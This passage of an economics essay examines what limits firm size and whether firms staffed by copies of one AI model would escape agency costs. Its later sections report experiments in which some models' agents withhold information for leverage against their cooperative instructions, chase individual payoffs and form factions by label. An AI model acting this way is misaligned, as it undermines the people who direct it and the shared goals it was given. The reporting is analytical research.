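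The loss in the example also stops rising at 100, because the chain can always ignore its data. A very large chain that saved more than 81 per shop on flour and advertising would therefore still do better than independent bakeries. Van Zandt and Radner derive their limit by assuming that a merger brings no such savings.

Delay does no harm to large firms in some industries. Suppose sales in every town depend on the same weather, apart from unpredictable daily variations. A few shops' figures are then as useful for forecasting a thousand shops' sales as for forecasting their own. A large chain can make the same forecast as a small one, scale it up and spread the cost over more shops. Van Zandt and Radner showed that cost per unit never rises with size in this case, provided the loss from a forecasting error depends on the error relative to the firm's size. This assumption is reasonable for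 a firm whose storage space grows with its sales.

They also constructed a case in which demand has both a common part and a local part, and past sales help to predict both. A firm that could process all its information instantly would gain by growing, but when processing takes time, the smallest possible firm has the lowest cost. The theory therefore predicts small firms mainly where local conditions change quickly and independently. Slow reports harm a fashion retailer more than a cement maker whose customers all follow the same construction cycle.

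Van Zandt and Radner acknowledged that there was little evidence beyond case studies. They cited a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms, although faster processing should allow larger ones. They suggested that better technology also speeds up a firm's competitors, so the firm's information goes out of date sooner. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either larger or smaller firms would fit it.

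### Who should learn what

A firm can reduce the number of reports by letting people solve most problems themselves. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, studied a firm in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to specialists. In this knowledge hierarchy, the managers' job is to answer difficult questions rather than to catch shirkers.

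Suppose every worker meets one problem a day. The most common kind accounts for 50 percent of problems, the next for 25 percent, the next for 12.5 percent, and so on. Teaching a worker to solve one more kind costs 10 per working day. A specialist costs 25 an hour and needs four hours to understand and answer a question, so each question costs 100.

Learning the third kind of problem saves a worker from asking on 12.5 percent of days. That is worth 12.50 a day, more than the 10 it costs. Learning the fourth kind would save only 6.25 a day, so workers should learn three kinds and pass the remaining 12.5 percent of problems to a specialist. Each worker then needs half an hour of a specialist's time a day, so one specialist can support 16 workers in an eight-hour day.

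| | Kinds of problem each worker learns | Problems passed up | Workers per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 3 | 12.5% | 16 |
| Learning costs 5 instead of 10 | 4 | 6.25% | 32 |
| A question takes two hours instead of four | 2 | 25% | 16 |

When learning is easier, workers solve more problems themselves and the specialist can support more workers. But when questions take less time, workers learn less and ask more often, which shifts decisions to the specialist. In this example, the extra questions offset the time saved on each one, so she still supports 16 workers.

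Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested the idea in *The distinct effects of information technology and communication technology on firm organization* (2014), using data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Their measures of easier access to knowledge were planning software, which shows plant managers what is happening across the business, and computer-aided design and manufacturing tools for production workers. Both were associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. Data networks, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers.

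These correlations might arise because firms that already trust their plant managers are more willing to buy them planning software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences in telecommunication costs caused by national regulations, which individual manufacturers do not choose, and their findings held up. This approach tests the effect of networks better than the effect of planning software. Countries with cheap telecommunications may also differ in other ways that affect how firms delegate.

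Other evidence suggests that knowledge hierarchies save a good deal of labour. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organization of American lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raised the industry's production by at least 30 percent. They fitted a model like Garicano's to the data, so the estimate depends on that model being roughly right. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey of this research, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, calls the empirical work "nascent" but so far supportive.

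None of this evidence shows that a knowledge hierarchy limits the size of a firm. In the example, a firm with 16 workers needs one specialist and a firm with 1,600 needs 100, so the proportion stays the same. Size can even help a firm make full use of its specialists. If each worker meets a certain fault once in 1,600 days, and a specialist needs a day to repair it, the large firm can keep that specialist fully occupied, while the small firm would need her only once every 100 days. The small firm might still hire her from outside for the day, as companies do with lawyers, if that is cheap enough.

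### Specialists who have to work together

Becker and Murphy (1994, first published 1992) argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of co-ordinating specialists and the amount of general knowledge available limit how finely people divide their work more often than the size of the market does. Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the limit.

Suppose each member of a team of *n* specialists produces 10√*n*, because a larger team lets everyone concentrate on a narrower task. Each must also spend time dealing with the others, which reduces their output by 0.5*n*. Net output per person is highest in a team of 100, at 50. In a team of 400, each person produces 200 but loses all of it to co-ordination. If the co-ordination loss halves to 0.25*n*, the best size rises to 400 and net output per person doubles to 100. Better general knowledge also favours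 larger teams. If it raises output per person from 10√*n* to 12√*n*, with the original co-ordination loss, the best size rises from 100 to 144.

Like shirking in teams, this limits the size of a group that shares a task rather than the size of the whole firm.

Specialists also develop their own vocabulary. Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat argued in 2007 that this helps determine the scope of a firm, because a language that suits one department's work may suit another's badly. In a hospital, for example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis to a neurologist and mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, to a cardiologist. The abbreviation saves time within each department but may cause misunderstandings between them.

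Suppose the staff of two repair departments have time to learn only three code words for four kinds of fault. Two of the faults make up 80 percent of the first department's work, and the other two make up 80 percent of the second's. If each department has its own code, it can give its two common faults a word each and use the third word for both rare ones, so only 20 percent of messages leave the fault unclear. If the departments share a code, two of the four faults have to share a word, and whichever two they choose, an average of 50 percent of messages are unclear.

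A shared code is therefore worthwhile only if the departments have enough to gain from working together. The more their work differs, the greater the drawbacks of sharing a code. A firm can instead keep several codes and employ managers to translate between departments, though this takes up the managers' time.

### Dividing the firm into modules

A firm could avoid much of this communication by dividing itself into modules, groups whose members work closely together and have little contact with other groups. If 1,000 people form 100 groups of ten, they need 4,500 links within the groups. Linking all the group leaders to one another adds 4,950. The total of 9,450 is less than 2 percent of the 499,500 links in the undivided firm.

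To get this saving, the groups make some decisions separately that they could have made better together. Van Zandt and Radner imagined many firms, each choosing the better of two projects. Suppose ranking two projects takes a manager a week. If there are 1,024 firms, they can all decide in the same week. If they merge to choose the best 1,024 of their 2,048 projects, the choice takes more than ten weeks, however many managers they employ.

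The delay may be worthwhile, because a joint choice lets a firm with two good projects carry out both. In the earlier example of an internal capital market, choosing the best two of four projects raised the return from 135 to 150. If the merged firm made the same proportional gain but lost 1 percent of its return for each week of delay, ten extra weeks would cancel the gain.

The merged firm could decide in one week by letting each division choose between its own two projects, but it would then choose no better than the separate firms did. Van Zandt and Radner argued that a firm that copies several small firms in this way has become several firms, even if they have the same owner. Listed companies with many shareholders in common, for example, are still separate firms.

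This answer depends partly on the definition of a firm. Van Zandt and Radner meant an enterprise that makes common decisions, such as how much to produce in total, whereas a court would look at who owns it. In their model, a firm can also divide a problem only into parts with no co-ordination between them. They acknowledged that the model may therefore underestimate the size of firms, since real firms delegate many decisions while co-ordinating others.

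Conflicting interests can give firms another reason to delegate. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models self-interested division managers who report to headquarters. Their reports become less informative as the need for co-ordination grows, so leaving decisions to the divisions can be best even when co-ordination is extremely important. If everyone shared a goal, managers would report honestly and headquarters would not want to take a successful division's profit. This would remove much of Williamson's objection to a merged firm that leaves its units alone. Loyal executives might still overrule a division by mistake because they act on older information, but they could avoid this by leaving fast-changing local decisions to the division. One owner could then hold a great many modules.

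In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt later studied hierarchies that can delegate some resource decisions to lower offices. Delegation allows a larger hierarchy, but accumulated delays across levels and administrative costs still limit its size. Van Zandt found that faster change in the environment makes the best hierarchy smaller and more decentralized, while faster processing by managers has the opposite effect. In the bakery example, clerks who worked twice as fast would gain no advantage if sales also changed twice as fast.

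## What the evidence shows about large firms' costs and size

Real firms give a better idea of how large a firm can become than models of delay, shirking and lobbying, which can produce almost any maximum size depending on the numbers used. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people (Walmart 2026), about 1.6 million of them in the United States (Walmart, *Our People*). It is the country's largest private employer and provides about 1 percent of its roughly 160 million jobs. Amazon has more than 1.5 million employees worldwide.

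Revenue would be a misleading measure of firm size. Walmart took in $713 billion in its 2026 financial year, but most of that paid for goods that other firms had made. Canbäck, Samouel and Price pointed out in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (2006) that the four largest companies by revenue in 1994 were Japanese trading houses, one of which had only about 7,000 employees.

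The largest American firms also employ more people than they used to. Canbäck, whose research used data for 1998, wrote that no American business then had more than a million employees or more than ten layers of management. Walmart and Amazon have both passed a million since, so the limit on a firm's size is not a fixed number of employees.

### Firms have no typical size

Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, counted American firms in 1997 by number of employees. Each class in his table covers firms about three times as large as those in the class before. These are the upper classes:

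| Employees | Firms | Ratio to the class before |
|---|---|---|
| 122–364 | 53,513 | |
| 365–1,093 | 14,903 | 0.28 |
| 1,094–3,280 | 4,909 | 0.33 |
| 3,281–9,841 | 1,657 | 0.34 |
| 9,842–29,524 | 610 | 0.37 |
| 29,525–88,573 | 178 | 0.29 |
| 88,574–265,720 | 48 | 0.27 |
| 265,721–797,161 | 6 | 0.13 |
| 797,162 or more | 0 | 0 |

Axtell concluded that firm sizes follow Zipf's law, under which the chance that a firm has at least *s* employees is proportional to 1/*s*. When *s* triples, the number of firms at least that large falls to about a third. He got nearly the same result when he measured size by revenue, and when he added 15.5 million businesses with no employees.

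Under Zipf's law there is no typical firm. If the smallest firm has one employee, half of all firms have fewer than two. The average depends on the size of the largest firm. It is about 7 employees if that firm has 1,000, and about 14 if it has a million.

Firm sizes vary widely, which is hard to reconcile with the textbook theory that cost per unit falls as a firm grows, reaches a minimum and then rises. Under that theory, competition should push firms towards the size with the lowest unit cost, so their sizes should cluster around it. Part of the variation arises because this size is larger for a steelmaker than for a hairdresser, but large and small firms also survive side by side in the same industry. Canbäck and colleagues explain this with a cost curve that is flat over a wide range of sizes and rises only for very large firms. On this view, diseconomies of scale explain why no firm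 has 50 million employees, but not why one firm has 200 employees and its competitor has 20,000.

Axtell's law may not be quite right. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, used confidential census records of nearly all private employers outside farming, for five years between 1982 and 2012. They found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, fits better than Zipf's law, even among very large firms. They also argued that Axtell's method, fitting a line to grouped data, is a poor way to tell the two apart. A lognormal distribution has fewer giant firms, and there is some sign of this in the last rows of the table. Zipf's law predicts about 16 firms with between 265,721 and 797,161 employees, a third of the 48 in the previous row, but there were only six. Firm sizes are extremely unequal under either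 distribution.

### How luck can produce giants

A few firms can become enormous even if size does not affect costs. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Suppose that 1,024 firms each start with 1,024 employees, and that in every decade half the firms of each size double and the other half shrink by half. After ten decades, one firm has doubled every time and has more than a million employees. Ten others have about 262,000 each, 252 have 1,024 again, and one has a single employee. The largest 11 firms, about 1 percent of them, employ 38 percent of all workers.

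This process leads to a lognormal distribution. Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini showed in 1958 that a similar model can produce a distribution like Zipf's. The scarcity of very large firms is therefore weak evidence of diseconomies of scale, since it could arise because few firms have long runs of good luck.

Axtell objected that such models contain no economic variables, so they describe the distribution without explaining it. Some of their details are also wrong. If Gibrat were right, growth rates would vary as much among large firms as among small ones, but Amaral (2001) reported that the spread depends on size. *Firm Sizes* (Axtell 2006) reported that a widely used random-growth model produced fluctuations quite unlike those of real firms. Random growth is still a useful benchmark. To show that size itself holds firms back, researchers need to find that large firms grow more slowly or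 have higher costs than similar smaller ones.

### Why rising costs are hard to observe

A firm that would suffer from being larger has good reason not to grow, so researchers rarely see the higher costs that growth would have caused. In the example used earlier for Coase's rule, one firm stops at 300 internal transactions, and a better-managed firm, whose costs rise half as fast, stops at 600. Both spend an average of about 3.50 per transaction, so a researcher comparing them would conclude that size has no effect on cost. But if the first firm had grown to 600 transactions, its average would have been about 5.

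Economies of scale also hide the extra cost of managing a larger firm. If a larger factory saves 10 per unit and the extra management adds 10, cost per unit doesn't change. Researchers therefore have to measure the two effects separately, as Canbäck and colleagues tried to do.

### A direct test of diseconomies of scale

Canbäck and colleagues studied 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as the main year. They tested four problems that Williamson had expected to worsen with size, and chose something observable to stand for each:

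| Problem | Measure |
|---|---|
| Employees feel little connection to the firm's purpose | Labour cost per employee |
| Senior managers become entrenched and out of touch | Officers' average years at the firm, and the firm's age |
| The firm cannot reward good work strongly enough | Research spending as a share of sales |
| Messages become distorted between layers | Number of layers of management |

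They then fitted a set of linked equations relating these measures to the number of employees, growth and profitability. All four problems increased with size. Entrenchment had the strongest effect on growth, which was 0.61 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in entrenchment. Weak incentives were associated with lower profitability (−0.37) and economies of scale with higher profitability (0.48). The gains and losses largely cancelled out, leaving little overall relationship between size and performance.

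Canbäck and colleagues found that the number of management layers had no statistically significant effect on growth or profitability. This counts against Williamson's 1967 theory, in which the leader loses some control at each layer. They also found that the problems of large size hurt growth more than profitability, so large firms may find it harder to keep growing than to run their existing business well.

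However, their measures could easily reflect something else. Old firms with long-serving officers may grow slowly because they are in old industries, such as steel. Research spending reduces this year's profit whether or not the researchers have good incentives. A firm with more employees will almost always have more layers, so that link is weak evidence of distorted messages. The measure of economies of scale is fixed cost squared, divided by sales, which doubles if a firm doubles in size with no change in its cost structure. The finding that large firms have greater economies of scale therefore results partly from the definition.

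Much of the data was also missing, with labour costs available for only 146 of the 784 firms and officers' tenure for 163, according to Canbäck's summary of his thesis. The study compared firms at one point in time instead of following them as they grew, and it did not compare each firm with others in its own industry. Canbäck and colleagues called for studies of single industries, longer periods and better measures. Their results fit the view that bureaucracy slows large firms but do not establish that size caused the slow growth.

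### Whether large firms have worse managers

Surveys of management practices find that larger firms are usually better managed. In the best-known of these, which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began in the 2000s, interviewers ask factory managers how they track production, set targets and reward staff. This finding does not show that growth improves management, because well-managed firms are more likely to grow.

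An experiment in India, reported by Bloom and colleagues in 2013, avoided this difficulty by choosing textile plants at random to receive free management consulting, while others received little. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year at the plants that received the full advice, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. Better management therefore allowed these firms to grow. But a firm's size was more closely related to the number of male relatives its owner could appoint as managers than to the quality of its management. Owners were reluctant to trust outsiders with money or materials, which suggests that agency costs limited the firms' growth.

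How a firm organizes its managers also affects its performance. In a multidivisional firm, each division runs its own operations and headquarters concentrates on strategy and investment. Canbäck and colleagues cite a 1978 study of petrochemical companies by Henry Armour and David Teece, in which this structure raised the return on shareholders' equity by about two percentage points between 1955 and 1968. Almost no large American manufacturer used the structure in 1919, but 84 percent did by 1979. If firms can raise the limit on their size by reorganizing, a limit observed in one period may not hold in the next.

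### A century of rising concentration

Large companies have gained ground on smaller ones, when they should have lost it if they suffered badly from diseconomies of scale. Adam Smith expected large companies run by hired managers to lose ground, because he thought "negligence and profusion" must always prevail in them. Using American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that the largest 1 percent of corporations owned 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent by the end of the period. The share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

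This timing helps reconcile their findings with those of Canbäck and colleagues, who described concentration in manufacturing as stable or falling. Much of the latter's evidence came from later decades, and some concerned jobs rather than assets. For example, large manufacturers' share of manufacturing employment fell from about 60 percent in 1979 to about 50 percent in 1994.

The difference between sales and jobs also appears in other countries. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann compared long-run official statistics for advanced market economies in *Business Concentration around the World* (2026). The top 1 percent of firms by sales typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent by the 2010s, but the top 1 percent by employment had about half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. Ma and colleagues suggest that automation may explain the difference, because large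 firms can more easily afford to replace labour with machines.

These figures would also fit a limit on how many people a firm can manage well, since such a limit would not stop the firm from buying more machines. However, NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026) reports that in retail and wholesale, employment concentration rose about as much as sales concentration. Shops have been harder to automate than factories, and large retailers found ways to manage many more people.

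Cao, Hyatt, Mukoyama and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Growth through New Establishments*, found that the average size of American firms grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly because firms, particularly very large ones, added workplaces. A chain that opens another shop adds a unit much like those it already has, with its own manager to make local decisions, so this kind of growth should add least to co-ordination costs.

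David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that changes in markets and technology increasingly favour the most productive firms in each industry, which they called superstar firms. For example, buyers can compare products more easily, and a firm can spread the cost of good software over all its sales. These firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages, so their growth helps explain why labour's share of national income has fallen. On this account, the benefits of size have grown, but the cost of managing a large firm may not have changed.

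National concentration can rise while local concentration falls. Suppose ten towns each have one grocer, and all ten grocers sell the same amount. A national chain opens a shop in every town and takes half the sales in each. The largest firm's national share rises from 10 to 50 percent, but the largest share in each town falls from 100 to 50 percent. Kwon and colleagues note that something like this may have happened as large firms entered more markets. Customers care more about the choice in their own town, but national concentration is more relevant to the limits of management because one head office has to run all ten shops.

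Rising concentration shows that the limit on firm size has moved or that most firms had not reached it, not that there is no limit. According to Ma and colleagues, the largest 1,000 American companies together take in about half of all company revenue, so no single company is close to taking in all of it.

### Other reasons why firms stop growing

Firms might also stop growing for reasons that have little to do with how they are organized. Demand limits how much of one product a firm can sell, but as Coase pointed out, the firm can then start selling another.

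Competition law can also stop a firm from growing. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, and many governments now review large mergers in advance. Ma and colleagues stress that such law aims to prevent anti-competitive behaviour rather than to limit size. A landlord who owns most of the flats in one neighbourhood may have more market power than a typical Walmart store. The law is therefore much more likely to stop a steelmaker from buying its main rival than from buying a film studio, and it does not explain why steelmakers seldom want to buy film studios.

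Robert Lucas argued in 1978 that firm size depends on scarce managerial talent. In a simple version of his model, a manager with talent *x* and *n* workers produces *x* × *n*^0.9. Each added worker contributes slightly less than the one before, and the manager hires until the next would add no more than the wage. Small differences in talent can therefore produce large differences in firm size. A manager who is 10 percent more talented should employ 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as many people.

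Scarce talent explains why some firms are larger than others, but Lucas also had to assume that managers have a limited ability to oversee more people. The exponent of 0.9 represents this limit. If it were 1, added workers would contribute as much as earlier ones, and the most talented manager could run the whole economy.

New firms may also overtake a large one before it can grow much further. An established firm has less reason than a newcomer to develop a product that would replace its own. Canbäck and colleagues cite a 1951 study by Warren Nutter that found no rise in overall concentration in the United States between 1899 and 1939, mainly because new industries with many small firms emerged while older industries consolidated. A large firm could buy the newcomers. If it avoids doing so because their founders would then work less hard, Williamson's incentive problem is again part of the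 explanation.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for:

| What limits the firm | What researchers should observe |
|---|---|
| Demand | When its market grows, the firm expands without a rise in cost per unit |
| Competition law | Firms merge with rivals when the law is relaxed, while mergers between unrelated businesses change little |
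| Scarce talent | The firm does worse after an exceptional chief executive dies, even if nothing else changes |
| Entrants' innovations | The firm loses customers to new products, although its own costs have not risen |
| Agency costs | Firms do more for themselves when it becomes cheaper to monitor employees |
| Co-ordination costs | Large firms do worst where local conditions change fastest, even if employees have no reason to shirk |

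American trucking provides a good test of agency costs. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard reported in 2004 that fewer drivers owned their trucks after the spread of on-board computers, which recorded how drivers treated the trucks. Ownership had given drivers a reason to look after the engine. Once firms could check this directly, they could own the trucks and employ the drivers. Easier monitoring therefore expanded the boundary of the firm, a change that neither demand nor competition law would explain.

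Companies also sometimes sell a healthy division that no regulator has told them to sell. Demand for the division's products has not changed in these cases, so a likely reason for the sale is that the two businesses are worth more apart. But the seller may need cash, or the buyer may have a better use for the division.

Coordination costs are the hardest to isolate. A firm can end up with the same unsold stock whether news arrived late or a manager held it back, and both problems are likely to be worse in a larger firm. To separate them, researchers would need a large organization whose members had no private interests to protect, and no human firm comes close to that.

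## Whether AI copies with shared goals would remove agency costs

A firm staffed by copies of one AI model might come closer. If every copy had the same goal, none would have private interests to protect, and a large firm might become much cheaper to run. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that such firms could grow far larger than today's companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) The argument has four premises:

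1. Many industries have large economies of scale.
2. Companies stop growing because the cost of co-ordinating people rises faster than the number of people.
3. Conflicting values cause almost all of that cost.
4. AI workers that all try to do what one person wants have no such conflict.

The economies of scale include a gain from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose a monopoly engine-maker spends 40 on each engine and charges an aircraft-maker 70. The aircraft-maker then turns away an order that would be profitable only if engines cost 50 or less. A single owner of both would count each engine at its cost of 40 and accept the order. Looking only at efficiency, Wei Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything, and thought some countries might nationalize their economies to achieve this.

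The argument depends most on the third premise. Wei Dai attributed many costs to conflicting values, including monitoring, auditing, wasteful signalling and trades that fail because one side hides what it knows, but did not estimate how large they are compared with other co-ordination costs. In the earlier illustration of Coase's rule, the firm stopped at 300 internal transactions because each one cost 0.01 more than the last. If conflict causes 80 percent of that rise, removing it lifts the limit to 1,500. If it causes 20 percent, the limit becomes 375. One firm could take over the whole economy only if conflict caused the entire rise. Economists have not established that conflict causes even most of the rise, and in Calvo and Wellisz's model shirking need not limit a firm's size at all.

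### What shared goals would remove

Suppose that everyone in a firm really does want the same outcome. Several of the earlier examples then end differently:

| Example | Total gain with private interests | Total gain with a shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred people divide their joint output equally | 0.995 | 50 |
| A manager stands between the owner and a foreman who alone knows his costs | 70 | 120 |
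| A boss chooses freely among ten candidates, compared with promoting by seniority | −2.1 | 1.5 |
| The station manager owns both the power station and the mine | 40 | 80 |
| A larger firm buys a unit from its owner-manager | 30 | 70 |

In the team of a hundred, a member who cares about the team's total result counts everything he adds and works fully, so nobody has to watch him. An AI firm must still pay for computing time, but a loyal copy would weigh that cost just as the firm would. The foreman would honestly report whether the job will cost 60 or 100, so the firm would no longer have to give up jobs worth doing.

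Candidates who cared only about the firm's results would not mind which of them was promoted, so the boss could ask each of them who was best. Division managers would request the budgets they needed, and headquarters would not have to give weak divisions extra capital to keep their managers happy.

Hold-up would disappear too, at least among those who share the goal. The mine manager who owns nothing would make an investment that costs 60 and adds 100, whoever receives the 100, so a merger that took away her property would no longer weaken her incentives. But copies of one model could still exploit each other if they served rival owners. An owner would therefore still have a reason to buy a supplier, and would have less to lose by doing so.

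Shared goals also remove most of Williamson's objection to selective intervention. If a unit's manager does not care which division's accounts show his profit, headquarters does not need to promise to leave the unit alone. Even if no one is selfish, headquarters might still interfere because it overrates its own judgement, as Williamson expected, or act on late or incomplete information.

Firms might respond to such savings suddenly. In Hadfield and Koh's model, firms merge or split according to the cost of keeping different capabilities together. As AI lowers that cost and similar capabilities become valuable in different markets, the model economy jumps from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

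### Keeping the copies loyal

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an employer might obtain a workforce with shared aims by using emulations, hypothetical software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. The employer could save an emulation at one moment, test its loyalties in staged situations and then make any number of copies. Experience might gradually change a copy's values, so each would work for a limited time and then consent to deletion, and a fresh copy would replace it. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for its aims, and expected competition to favour such groups unless governments prevented it.

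When the firm deletes a copy, it loses what the copy has learned. If a fresh copy needs two hours to catch up on a customer's affairs, and the firm replaces it every ten hours, each copy spends a fifth of its working time catching up. Replacing copies every hundred hours reduces that to 2 percent but gives each copy's values ten times as long to change. Shulman suggested saving a new version once a copy had learned what it needed for a job. That would preserve the knowledge, but also any change in the copy's values up to that point.

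In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagined a similar firm built from AI models. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every product and answer every customer, and Google would have no principal-agent problem with its employees. Patel was only 25 percent sure that this picture was roughly right.

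A copy of a successful chief executive may also have his ambition. If 30,000 managers each want to run Google, their identical desires conflict, because only one of them can run it.

### Why identical copies can still disagree

Copies given the same instruction can still pursue different outcomes if the instruction is "Let my task succeed," because "my task" refers to a different task for each copy. Suppose two copies run separate projects and the firm has enough computing time for only one. If both want the firm to earn as much as possible, they will give the time to the more profitable project. If each wants its own project to succeed, they will compete for the time, and each will have a reason to exaggerate its project's prospects.

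Many models of conflict inside firms already assume that people are alike. The ten candidates who wasted 3.6 on lobbying were identical, and so were the team members who shirked. They came into conflict because each wanted the post, or an easier day, for himself. Making workers identical therefore does not prevent conflict unless it also gives them a shared goal.

Identical copies may have another way to co-operate, even with selfish goals. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might be able to base their behaviour on one another's source code. For example, each of two candidates could refrain from lobbying if the other's code showed that it would refrain too. In theory this allows co-operation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But today's models are neural networks, and Hadfield and Koh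 call their workings "largely mysterious". Inspecting the code would also not reveal whether a colleague was telling the truth about something only it had seen.

*AGIs as collectives*, an essay about groups of generally intelligent AIs, points out that the members of such a group may start out identical and still have conflicting goals. A reader's comment on the essay distinguishes copies that match bit for bit, copies that have the same network but no memories in common, and copies whose networks developers have trained further from a common ancestor. A large firm would probably need copies with different memories, because they would do different jobs. It might also tell a copy in purchasing to cut costs and a copy in quality control to reduce defects, and the two would then disagree about whether to buy cheaper steel.

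The firm could instead tell every copy to maximize the value of the whole business. Training copies to do this is harder, because one copy's work rarely has a visible effect on the whole firm's value. Hadfield and Koh say that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. A copy with that goal might rush each customer and leave the complaints to a colleague, much as the fitter in the earlier example neglected his apprentices when his firm paid him for repairs. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's reward to writing a contract, which is always incomplete, so the copies' goals would have the same gaps.

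### Experiments with copies of one model

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether copies of a model co-operate when instructed to. Each run had ten agents using the same model. The agents held different pieces of information, and a public directory showed who held what. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent was instructed to maximize the revenue of the whole system and co-operate with the others. But the $10,000 for a finished task went to the agent that submitted it, and a board showed how much each agent had earned.

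Yadav and colleagues used as their ceiling the score of a simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted work at once. It completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that ceiling, while OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent and its more capable o3 only 17 percent. Across the eight models in the study, general ability did not predict the score.

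An agent might do badly because it would not help or because it could not do the job. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the necessary requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, and the agents had only to ask for what they needed and submit their finished tasks. The results, as percentages of the ceiling, were:

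| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

The agents using o3 could do the job, since they reached 95 percent when they were guaranteed answers. The agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, as they shared information readily but were poor at requesting it and finishing their tasks.

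The agents also wrote private notes before they acted. Yadav and colleagues found that 39 percent of o3's notes contained language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. In one note, an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it could have given the information away without losing anything. They found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

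Withholding does not explain every low score. Agents using o3-mini answered about 95 percent of requests in the ordinary version, and their score fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system made the requests for them. Selfishness alone would not obviously cause that fall, and the agents may instead have struggled to attend to so many requests. The evidence of deliberate withholding is clearest for o3 and GPT-5-mini.

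Yadav and colleagues then paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The agents using o3 completed 100 tasks instead of 34, and GPT-5-mini's output rose by about 75 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by only 1 percent because its agents were already sharing. A firm staffed by copies of o3 would therefore have needed bonuses, which shared goals were supposed to make unnecessary. Even with bonuses, it would have achieved only about half of what was possible.

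A further test doubled the number of agents to 20, which roughly doubled the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 fell the most, from over 40 percent of the ceiling to about 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65 to 51 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 79 to 73 percent, while o3 hardly changed. Some losses can therefore grow with group size. But the test does not show whether conflict caused these losses, because in the smaller group DeepSeek-R1 had answered only about half of the requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 had answered most of them.

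The experiment shows that identical weights and a common instruction do not guarantee a shared goal in practice. Copies may still be able to share one, since Gemini 2.5 Pro came close. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested newer models in a game based on Holmström's team problem. An agent could earn a small reward by answering its own question, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a danger facing a colleague. It could then warn the colleague and help the team succeed. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that cared only about its own payoff should help if it would receive more than 45 percent of the team's reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this kind of calculation almost perfectly, switching from never helping to always helping as its share rose from just below the break-even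 point to just above it.

Two of Anthropic's models helped more often when they would lose by helping. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46 percent of these cases and Fable 5 in 98 percent, although both understood the payoffs. In that test, however, a script controlled the other agents. When the agents played the whole game themselves, those using Fable 5 rarely paid to help once the fee reached 0.15, and their team never succeeded at any fee.

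Malenfant gave each agent its own payoff, so the results concern agents with individual goals rather than shared ones. They suggest that a firm should be careful about scoring each copy on its individual results, because at least one recent model responds to such a score much as the self-interested worker in economics textbooks would.

Group labels alone may divide agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed nine to 25 agents from as many as five model families in co-operative games. Agents that could see one another's family preferred to deal with their own, though the task did not reward this. The preference persisted when the labels were shuffled or arbitrary, and disappeared when the researchers removed the labels. A firm that assigns its copies to "Sales" and "Purchasing" might create factions in the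 same way, but the groups in the study contained different models, so the effect could be weaker among copies of one model.

### A united workforce and its owners

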